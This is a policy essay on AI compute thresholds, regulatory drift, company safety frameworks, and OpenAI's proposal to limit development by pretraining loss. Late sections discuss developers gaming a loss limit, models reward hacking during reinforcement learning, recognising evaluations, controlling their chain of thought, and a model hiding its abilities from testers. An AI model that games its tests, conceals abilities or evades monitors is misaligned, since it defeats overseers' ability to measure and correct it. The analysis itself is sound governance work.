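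Outsiders who don't know a model's size can estimate its training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, each chip's top speed and the average share of that speed used. For example, 20,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, running for 90 days at 40 per cent of their top speed, perform about 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

Compute appealed to lawmakers for practical reasons. A developer has to plan it before training begins, so a rule can take effect before a dangerous model exists. Counting it takes very little effort compared with testing for dangerous capabilities, and outsiders can check a company's claim against its chips, electricity use and cloud bills. *Beyond FLOPs* lists other ways to sort models, including benchmark scores, revenue and number of users, but those figures are available only once the model is finished or on sale.

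### The legal thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total, and classes such a model as posing systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold using other criteria, such as benchmark results and the number of users.

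Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the original is a systemic-risk model and the company can neither find out nor estimate the original's training compute, the cutoff is a third of the legal threshold for systemic risk, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The guidelines accept estimates of compute that are within 30 per cent of the true figure.

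American state laws set the compute threshold ten times higher. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and modification, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Anyone who has trained or started training such a model is a frontier developer, and must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. A frontier developer with gross annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same compute threshold and, since a 2026 amendment, the same revenue condition. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

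### Where the drift comes from

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. One example is the mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the model works on each piece of text. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) points out that many such improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In its invented example, mixture-of-experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations but 4 times at 10²⁵. A regulator should therefore measure algorithmic progress at amounts of compute close to its threshold, because small experiments could make that progress look much slower than it is.

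Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards the successful attempts, can make a model that has already learned from text much more capable. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index began to grow 90 per cent faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning and reasoning models. The timing suggests that this shift caused the faster growth, but doesn't prove it.

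Reinforcement learning is a particular problem for the Commission's one-third rule. If a model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train and another company adds 5 × 10²⁴ operations of reinforcement learning, that company has used only a sixth of the original compute, so it does not become the provider, however much more capable the model is afterwards.

None of these thresholds includes the computation a model uses when answering questions. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness more than tripled when testers allowed it more reasoning, although its training compute had not changed.

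Developers can also use distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers so that it gains some of that model's ability without repeating all of its training. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them so closely. Distillation accounts for only part of the difference, since followers also copy proven methods and sometimes steal secrets. New York's legislature anticipated the use of distillation, and the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 explicitly covered some distilled models.

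### How quickly a line goes out of date

Suppose the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of *r* each year. A model trained with *T* operations *n* years from now will then be as capable as one trained with *T* × *rⁿ* operations today.

If *r* is 3, a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in two years' time will match one that would need 9 × 10²⁶ today, or about 10²⁷. If *r* is 6, it will match one that would need 3.6 × 10²⁷. To keep catching models of the same capability, the regulator has to divide the line by *rⁿ*:

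| Years after setting the line | Line needed if *r* = 3 | Line needed if *r* = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

The threshold becomes ten times too high after about 25 months at the slower rate and 15 months at the faster one. Even at the slower rate, three months of drift add as much error as the 30 per cent that the Commission's guidelines accept.

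The calculation depends on the dangerous level of capability staying the same. If software makers learn to fix flaws faster, for example, a model may have to be stronger to cause the same harm, so the compute threshold can come down more slowly.

### Anthropic's disclosure

In December 2026 Anthropic published evidence that the state laws' compute threshold was already too high. Kaplan (2026) shared Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a response to OpenAI's proposal to limit AI development by pretraining loss. On the same day his co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many had used far fewer. The figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's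 Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

According to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks algorithms have contributed so much to recent progress that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in one training run, even with no limit on the pace of its research. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because running experiments and producing synthetic training data require so much of it. This weakens the case for limits on single training runs more than the case for a cap on a company's research compute, such as the one Dean and Larsen propose.

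The word "most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion, notes that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶ operations without contradicting the statement. He had previously guessed that the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶, and now thinks about a quarter of that is more likely, which would put them below 10²⁶. He based his guess on chip performance and the prices of Anthropic's models, so even a careful outside estimate can put a model on the wrong side of the threshold.

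How SB 53 applies to Anthropic depends on the company's largest training run. If any of its models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, Anthropic is a frontier developer and must have a safety framework, but it doesn't have to publish the law's report when it releases a model that used less. If none did, the law doesn't apply to Anthropic, even though the company has written a framework for it. Anthropic could also gradually fall outside the law as training becomes more efficient. Nesov supposes that Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that methods discovered since then are three times as efficient. On those assumptions, an equally capable model would now take 10²⁶ operations, which doesn't exceed the law's threshold.

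*Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, also reports McCandlish's claim that relying on the 10²⁶ FLOPs threshold had left the Hugging Face attack outside regulation. The claim is hard to check because AI companies usually keep their training compute secret.

The disclosure also matters for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large groups of chips. backslashN discusses a proposal called Plan A, under which developers would publish their algorithmic advances because inspectors would monitor every group of chips large enough to use them dangerously. If frontier models need less compute than the plan assumed, smaller, unmonitored groups could become dangerous sooner. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need, which the disclosure doesn't reveal.

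### The proposal for a lower line

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June 2026, had already proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The rules would apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research and development budget above $1 billion. The budget test would cover companies that have large research budgets but no products, which escape SB 53's duties for large developers. A small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply would still fall outside the rules.

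McCandlish says that Anthropic described the 10²⁶ threshold as a starting point when it supported SB 53. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because he believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently and has more models between the two thresholds. This counts against the suspicion that Anthropic only wants to burden its rivals, although he concedes that he can't see its rivals' figures.

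A tenfold cut is reasonable if compute requirements are falling quickly. If a threshold of 10²⁶ was right when Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, it would need to drop to 10²⁵ by January 2027 if requirements fall sixfold each year, or by November 2027 if they fall threefold. The new threshold would then go out of date as fast as the old one did. Anthropic acknowledges that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall over time, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense.

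### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the thresholds should serve only as a first filter, as Koessler and colleagues recommend, and should not be expected to measure danger. A threshold used this way has to be low enough to include every model that might be dangerous.

Suppose lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ brings in 100 more models, testing each costs $1 million, and one of them is dangerous. Finding the dangerous model then costs $100 million. SB 53 treats damage of more than $1 billion as catastrophic. If finding the model would prevent damage on that scale, the testing is worth the money as long as the model had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing it.

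This reply suits the European law better than the Californian one. The Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵, so a capable model that gets past the filter may still come under the rules. SB 53 has no such second route. It assigns duties by compute and revenue alone, and so uses compute to make a decision that Koessler and colleagues would leave to capability tests.

### Watching for drift

The most direct sign of drift is a fall in the smallest amount of training compute that produces a given capability. A regulator could measure this every six months with a fixed private test. If the most efficient model to score 60 per cent took 10²⁶ operations to train when the regulator set the threshold, and a new model reaches that score with 4 × 10²⁵, the regulator should lower the threshold to 4 × 10²⁵. It is also a warning sign if a model below the threshold ranks among the most capable or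 is involved in a serious incident.

A regulator can't see any of this if it gets information only about models above the threshold. SB 53's reporting requirements begin at 10²⁶ operations, so California depended on a voluntary statement to learn that frontier models were trained with less compute than that. The duty to report compute and a few test results should therefore start well below the threshold for heavier duties, perhaps at a tenth of it.

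Capability tests also go out of date, often faster than compute thresholds. The Memo's *Special edition* (2026) quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which found that the model had saturated most of the company's automated tests of AI research ability. The tests could therefore no longer help rule out that the model had reached the next level of autonomy in Anthropic's policy. The report's estimates of how much the model raised productivity ranged from 30 to 700 per cent, which is far too wide a range for a trigger. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* describes the shortage of useful tests as a general problem, since companies justify releasing models partly by pointing to upper bounds on their risk. It suggests testing models on problems that nobody has solved yet.

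### Who may move the line

A legislature has the best claim to change a law, but it may take years. Under the AI Act, the Commission can itself amend the threshold to reflect better algorithms or hardware, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. Under Anthropic's framework, an agency would review the criteria at least once a year, with judicial and other safeguards against too much discretion.

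The objection to giving an agency this power is that the agency might misuse it. In his blog post *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz describes an early criticism of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress modelled on the state laws. The critic accepted that the bill would not kill open-source AI, but warned that the regulator could move the thresholds. Mowshowitz replies that a law can't exempt every open model in all circumstances and also deal with catastrophic risks.

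A legislature could reduce the danger by setting a range, such as 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations, and letting the agency move the threshold within it by no more than the measured drift. The agency could then respond to new algorithms but could not ban small models or exempt the largest ones.

According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would permanently override state rules, and Anthropic's draft bill would override some of them. If Congress then left a federal threshold unchanged for ten years, states could not set a lower one as a backup. Anthropic argues in its framework that Congress should override state laws only if it passes a federal regime at least as strong as the strictest measures the framework proposes.

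California may also come to rely less on compute. In November 2026 Newsom released recommendations that would have the state set mandatory safety standards for all AI companies and would create a power to cap the use of AI systems to design their successors. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that companies would also have to undergo independent testing throughout training and deployment. This testing could catch a dangerous model that took little compute, as long as the state doesn't use the old compute threshold to decide which companies must be tested.

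### Expiry and notice

An expiry date is meant to force a decision, but its effect depends on what happens if nobody makes one. If the duties end, companies have a reason to delay renewal. A safer default is for the threshold to fall on a fixed schedule unless the agency finds that drift has been slower. Suppose a threshold of 10²⁶ operations falls threefold each year but would need to fall sixfold to keep up with drift. After two years, it would be four times too high. Without the schedule, it would be 36 times too high.

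Developers need notice of a new threshold because they plan large training runs months ahead. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, it will fall by a further factor of about 1.7 during a six-month notice period, so the agency should set the threshold for the date it takes effect. The agency should also apply new testing duties to models already in training, so that developers can't avoid them by starting runs early.

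### Preventing convenient changes

A company or regulator that learns its threshold was too strict should be able to loosen it. But a threshold causes little inconvenience until a model reaches it, so pressure to loosen it comes just as it is about to take effect. Anyone judging a proposed change can ask whether the same evidence would have justified it a year earlier, when no model was close. New evidence that the proxy overstates danger may pass this test, but the burden of complying with the threshold is not a sufficient reason to loosen it.

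Three requirements would make it harder for a company to change a trigger for its own convenience. An outside reviewer should have to approve any loosening, though the company can tighten the trigger on its own. A model that has already crossed the old threshold should stay under the old trigger. The company should also publish the results under both versions. These requirements will sometimes keep an unnecessary restriction in force for several months, but that is acceptable when a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

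### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Company frameworks are especially easy to loosen because the company bound by the rules can rewrite them. Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a model's capabilities. It dropped this promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

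Kaplan told *TIME* magazine that it would help nobody for Anthropic to stop training models while its competitors raced ahead. Anthropic also argued that tests often can't establish whether a model has crossed a threshold, which its experience with Opus 4.6 supports, and that one company can't implement some of the strongest safeguards alone. But under the cost rule, a test that can't rule out danger is a reason for more caution, so it doesn't justify dropping the pause.

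Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, welcomed the emphasis on public reporting. But he worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow slowly and never set off an alarm.

Whatever its motive, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause at a bad time. Earlier the same month, it had reported that its tests could no longer help rule out a higher level of autonomy, so the promise might soon have required it to pause. A rewrite this large probably took more than a few weeks, so it may have begun before that report. Earlier versions had also already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent protection. Even so, no outside reviewer could delay the change or keep the old promise in force for existing models.

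### OpenAI's clause on competitors

OpenAI put its exception in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, well before it had to decide about Astra. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's and share evidence that they are stronger.

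The cost rule partly supports both companies' reasoning. Suppose a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, so a company should act at a probability of about 5 per cent. If a competitor's model would cause 80 per cent of the harm anyway, acting prevents only a fifth as much. The ratio falls from 20 to 4, and the company should wait until the probability reaches 20 per cent. But the company makes the 80 per cent estimate itself, and wanting to release its model gives it a reason to estimate high.

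The argument is also less convincing when several companies use it. Suppose one developer's safeguards stop 50 per cent of attacks, and OpenAI responds by lowering its own from 95 to 60 per cent. A third company with the same clause could then cite OpenAI and lower its own to 65 per cent. Both companies would still have stronger safeguards than the one they cited, but the least careful developer would have led both to weaken them. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI decides whether the condition is met.

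OpenAI's clause is a better way to revise rules than Anthropic's rewrite because it states beforehand when the company may loosen its rules and how far. Neither gives an outsider a veto. A company may still choose to slow down on its own judgement. According to 机器之心, Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. But Anthropic chose when to delay and for how long, so a competitor or regulator could not have relied on the delay in advance.

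## Assessing pretraining loss as a limit on AI development

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published a proposal by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to use pretraining loss to limit AI development. Developers would agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and promise not to cross the first until researchers reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

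As a decision trigger, the proposal has a target quantity (capability beyond what people can monitor), a proxy and an action, but it doesn't yet have a threshold, an agreed measuring procedure or anyone to judge the result. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He welcomed OpenAI's data and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

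### What log-perplexity measures

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss, measures how improbable the model found the tokens that actually came next:

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁, …, *xᵢ*₋₁),

where *N* is the number of tokens in the test text and *p* is the probability the model gave to token *xᵢ* after reading the ones before it. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, their contributions are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and the average is 1.03. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose between two equally likely tokens.

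Pachocki connects particular values with new abilities. The perplexities below assume that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive use of written reasoning |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
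| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further major abilities, not yet known |

The test text is code from OpenAI's codebase that the company kept out of training. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes the falling curve as evidence that pretraining is still improving. But the curve measures how well models predict code, and Pachocki accepts that code prediction would be a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they trained on.

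### The case for using loss

Pachocki describes pretraining as building a compressor. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because a program has to store only what the model failed to predict. In his view, new abilities arise mainly during pretraining, and later training and prompting bring them out.

A loss limit would have some practical advantages. Tests written for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4, whereas OpenAI has used loss throughout. A developer could also stop a large run before crossing the limit, because loss can be forecast before the run and monitored during it.

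Pachocki worries most that AI will start making discoveries about pretraining itself. OpenAI had given its models open mathematics problems for more than a year, and they began solving one after another when it upgraded to the model at 0.76. He thinks a similar run of discoveries about pretraining could come as early as 2027, and that research on alignment and monitoring probably won't keep up. Loss would measure the resulting progress whether people or AI systems made the discoveries.

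The mathematics story is weak evidence that lower loss caused the new ability. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that many things about models improve at the same time. The model at 0.76 may also have had better reinforcement learning. To separate the effects of loss and reinforcement learning, OpenAI could train several base models to different losses, give them all the same later training and compare the results.

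Pachocki names four difficulties himself:

- Companies use different test sets and training data, so their losses are hard to compare.
- Loss doesn't correspond to any task that people care about.
- It leaves out progress after pretraining. Written reasoning makes a model far more capable without reducing its loss.
- Nobody knows the lowest loss possible on a given text. Near that floor, small reductions will correspond to large gains in capability.

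Omitting later training is a familiar problem. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that laws on frontier AI largely assumed more advanced AI would come from larger pretraining runs, even as companies were turning to reasoning methods.

### Testing loss against capability

Kaplan compared loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

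| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's ECI | Result with a loss limit of 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | Allowed |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Stopped |

If the critical level were an ECI score of 145, a loss limit of 0.89 would fail to stop o3, which is over that level, and would wrongly stop GPT-4.5, which is 8 points under it. Moving the limit can't correct both errors, because any loss limit that stops o3 also stops GPT-4.5.

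Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same pretraining loss, but their ECI scores are 130, 133 and 140. Independent data also suggest that training after pretraining accounts for much of the recent progress. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

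In effect, Kaplan argues that pretraining loss puts a lower bound on a model's capability, but no upper bound. A low loss means that a base model has learned a lot, so a competent developer can get at least a certain level of performance from it. But reinforcement learning can add a great deal of capability without changing the loss, so a high loss doesn't show that a model's capability is limited. A limit on danger needs an upper bound on capability, because its purpose is to show that the models it allows are safe.

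Kaplan chose cases in which later training changed a lot but loss hardly changed, so they don't show how loss and capability are related in general. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell and capability rose. According to thezvi, OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, then fell sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards. A loss limit might have missed most of the progress between 2023 and 2025 but still slowed progress in 2026. But thezvi also notes that GPT-5.5 has about the same loss as GPT-4.5, a much older model, so a loss limit could still miss progress after 2025.

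Kaplan's figures are strong evidence against using loss alone, but Pachocki had proposed using it with other measurements. A rule triggered by a loss of 0.89 or below, or by an ECI score of 145 or above, would stop o3, but it would still stop GPT-4.5 unnecessarily.

### Where the limit could go

Pachocki hasn't said where the first limit should be. He expects major new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He also says nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at the earlier values. A company therefore can't derive a loss limit from a particular harm, as it can at least try to do with a capability threshold, and would be setting the limit as a precaution against unknown abilities.

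How soon OpenAI might reach that range depends on whether loss keeps falling at its recent pace. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out its unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. At the recent pace, loss would take less than five months to fall from 0.76 to 0.70 and about six months to fall to 0.68. At the earlier pace, it would take 2.7 and 3.6 years respectively.

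The fit relies on few models, and the recent period covers less than a year. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power and less to automation, though AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. The sevenfold figure doesn't mean that capability is improving seven times as fast. METR found only about a twofold acceleration in capability at Anthropic, although differences between the companies may explain some of the gap.

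Equal reductions in loss are hard to interpret because the lowest possible loss is unknown. If that floor were 0.60 on OpenAI's test, falling from 0.99 to 0.91 would remove 21 per cent of the remaining avoidable error, while falling from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove 50 per cent. If it were 0.30, the figures would be 12 and 17 per cent. A limit just below 0.70 might therefore be one ordinary step beyond today's models or a very large one.

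The safety margin would have to allow for better training after pretraining. GPT-4o and o3 differ by 22 ECI points with almost no difference in loss. GPT-4.5 scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower, so by a very rough calculation, a gain of 22 points from better pretraining would require a reduction of about

(22/10) × 0.028 = 0.062.

The limit would have to be about 0.76 to keep developers below the capability that a loss of 0.70 would bring with current methods, even after another improvement as large as o3's. OpenAI has already reached that value. The estimate relies on a comparison between two older models, but it suggests that a limit far enough ahead for developers to accept may come too late to ensure safety.

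### Comparing loss between companies

OpenAI's and Anthropic's published loss curves can't show which company has the better base model. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan explains that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

Part of the problem is the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict 1,000 bytes of text equally well, each with a total loss of 200. The first model's tokenizer divides the text into 250 tokens, so its log-perplexity, or average loss per token, is 200/250 = 0.80. The second model's tokenizer produces 200 longer tokens, so its log-perplexity is 200/200 = 1.00. A limit of 0.89 would stop the first model and allow the second, although both predict the text equally well.

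Dividing by the length of the text instead removes this difference:

bits per byte = *L* × (number of tokens / number of bytes) / ln 2.

Both models score 0.29 on this measure. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested using it to compare companies, according to thezvi. Companies would also need a common test text.

With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft has already tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set. It reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two companies use the same tokenizer, so Microsoft did not need to convert the result. Researchers can also use this comparison to test the proxy. If Microsoft's finished model proves much less capable than Sol, pretraining loss will have failed to predict an important difference between them.

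Suleyman acknowledged that Microsoft's access to OpenAI's test set was a special case. Text from one company's codebase is also not an ideal common standard, because OpenAI's models may have trained on related code, which would lower their loss without making them better in general. That would put OpenAI at a disadvantage under a limit on loss. An outside organisation could assemble a private test set covering several kinds of text, and the AI Futures Project, a research group that studies AI forecasts and policy, thinks this would be fairly easy.

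OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may also have affected the shape of its curve, and thezvi relays a concern that the company may not have corrected for this. If the new tokenizer uses fewer, longer tokens, GPT-4o would appear worse relative to GPT-4 than it was. That could hide some early progress, but a change in 2024 can't by itself explain a faster fall among models released in 2026.

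The philosopher Toby Ord suspects more broadly that the curve's shape is a product of the measurement. thezvi considers this unlikely, but possible because OpenAI admits that its test set is small. If the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 2 and the tokens are independent, a test of 10,000 tokens has a standard error of 0.02, nearly as large as the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. A million tokens would reduce the error to 0.002. The measured differences between models are more precise than this, because all the models are tested on the same text.

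Random error is unlikely to make successive models look better, but a leak could if newer training sets included copies of the test code. Anthropic's curve is a partial check because it uses different data. 机器之心 describes three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026, and the November model has a much lower loss than the other two. This makes it less likely that the recent fall is specific to OpenAI's test.

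### How easily developers could game it

A developer can game a limit on how low pretraining loss may go by raising the measured loss while keeping the product almost unchanged. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), a post from the AI Futures Project, gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could still be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text containing that letter, because it gives the letter zero probability and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

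An auditor would notice that trick at once, but a developer could more subtly take a base model with a loss of 0.76 and make it assign a probability of one in a billion to one test token in every 150, choosing tokens it could otherwise predict easily. Each of these tokens would add about 20.7 to the total loss, raising the average by 0.14 to 0.90. The model would then pass a rule that requires loss to stay above 0.89. A short period of further training might remove the defect before release, and customers would never see the base model.

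Auditors could check the training code and data for such changes. They could also briefly train a copy of the model to see whether its loss falls suddenly. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would probably detect blatant gaming, but some cases would be hard to classify. A company might train its model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in missing words, because these methods work better. The usual loss would no longer be a fair measure of the model, even though the company wasn't trying to evade the limit.

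Lowering an ECI score is more expensive if the score comes from the product on sale, because a generally weaker model would lose customers. Kaplan makes a related criticism, citing Goodhart's law to argue that a loss limit would be easier to manipulate.

This advantage mostly disappears for unreleased models. They have no customers, so a poor score wouldn't reduce sales, and the company could give testers a restricted version. Kaplan's main concern is AI that improves itself without human oversight, and a company could begin that process with an internal model. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. An ECI limit would therefore be easiest to game for the models most relevant to Kaplan's concern.

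### Moving effort into reinforcement learning

A limit on pretraining loss would leave reinforcement learning unrestricted and encourage developers to put more money and computing power into it, which they could do without breaking or gaming the rule. Larsen and colleagues think today's base models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human. That system could probably develop stronger AI despite the limit.

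Kaplan thinks this shift could also make models less safe. If a reinforcement learning task rewards the wrong thing, a model may learn to pursue the score instead of doing what its developers intended. He supports the concern with results from Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, in which a lower score is better. The scores fall as the pretrained models get larger:

| Model | Misalignment score |
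|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The largest model's score is 16 per cent lower than the smallest model's. If larger base models behave better, a rule that keeps base models small and encourages more reinforcement learning could be harmful.

This is weak evidence for that conclusion. It covers only four models from one company, which may differ in their safety training as well as their size. Kaplan warns that models' growing awareness of evaluations complicates the result, since larger models might score better partly because they recognise the tests more often. Above all, the scores compare models by size rather than by the amount of reinforcement learning. A better experiment would start from one base model, vary the amount and quality of reinforcement learning, and measure how often each version misbehaves in ordinary use.

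There is also a safety argument for limiting pretraining. Pachocki expects models with lower loss to be better at recognising tests and harder to audit with current methods. Kaplan concedes that stronger base models can do more reasoning without writing it down. He also reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what its chain of thought contains when asked to. He suggests strengthening the separate monitoring models as the models they monitor grow, so that the monitors can still detect actions such as escaping a restricted environment or tampering with a test.

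Reinforcement learning may therefore create more bad behaviour, while stronger pretraining may make bad behaviour harder to see. No published experiment shows which effect is larger. Developers can at least look for bad behaviour that emerges during reinforcement learning. OpenAI tracks signs of misalignment throughout this stage and uses them to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run.

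### Progress that accumulates behind the limit

Larsen and colleagues analysed a simple version of the proposal, in which companies would not train any model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They warn that researchers would keep discovering better methods without using them in large runs. This stock of unused progress is called an overhang. If the limit ended, or a company decided to break it, capabilities could rise very quickly. Someone could also steal the methods or leak them to a developer that had not accepted the limit.

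For example, if a limit held OpenAI at a loss of 0.76 for a year while its methods and computing power kept improving at the recent pace, the next model could have a loss of about 0.60, skipping the whole range in which Pachocki expects new abilities to appear. This is close to a worst case, because the company might not be able to apply all its discoveries at once, and loss can't fall below the unknown floor.

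Most ways of slowing AI create some overhang. For example, a company that moves computing power away from research can later move it back. Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the later burst of progress does more damage than the extra time was worth. A company could also lift the limit gradually. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to restrict both large pretraining runs and research on better pretraining methods.

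They nevertheless support a loss limit if a reasonable outside party decides whether companies have complied, a role that Pachocki's proposal doesn't mention. They expect the limit to slow progress somewhat and to establish a standard that companies could later extend to reinforcement learning. They accept an imperfect threshold mainly because they think AI development should already slow down, so they worry less about restricting a model too early. Someone who considers unnecessary delays very harmful would find the proposal much less attractive.

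The argument also assumes that companies would keep working on a broader agreement. If they treated the loss limit as sufficient, stronger rules could become less likely. Larsen and colleagues judge that the benefit of creating a standard probably outweighs this danger, but they offer no direct evidence.

### Kaplan's alternative

Kaplan proposes a combination of measures instead of a single loss threshold. Companies would use ECI or similar benchmarks after all training, test directly whether models can evade monitoring, track how much AI speeds up research and embed outside auditors. They would also wait before using a new frontier model internally to develop its successor.

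An ECI threshold would order the four OpenAI models more sensibly than loss does, but comparing companies is a problem with both measures. According to *Epoch AI*, a set of independent notes on the organisation of that name, Anthropic's version of ECI uses about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few results connect these benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's index is not directly comparable with Epoch's.

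Epoch AI's public version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives o3 a score of 147.1, with a 90 per cent interval from 145.3 to 148.5, while Anthropic's version gives it 149. A threshold of 148 would therefore stop the model under Anthropic's version but allow it under the public one. An outside organisation would have to fix one version and one set of benchmarks, including enough private tests to prevent companies from training for them. Even then, an ECI result would come later than a loss measurement, because testers need a finished model.

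Testing whether a model can evade monitoring comes closest to measuring the target quantity in Pachocki's proposal, because the result would show directly whether people can still supervise the model. But a model able to hide its abilities, as Astra was in OpenAI's adversarial tests, might pass by concealing its ability to evade monitoring. A low score should therefore count as reassuring only if the testers can also catch models that they have trained to hide this ability.

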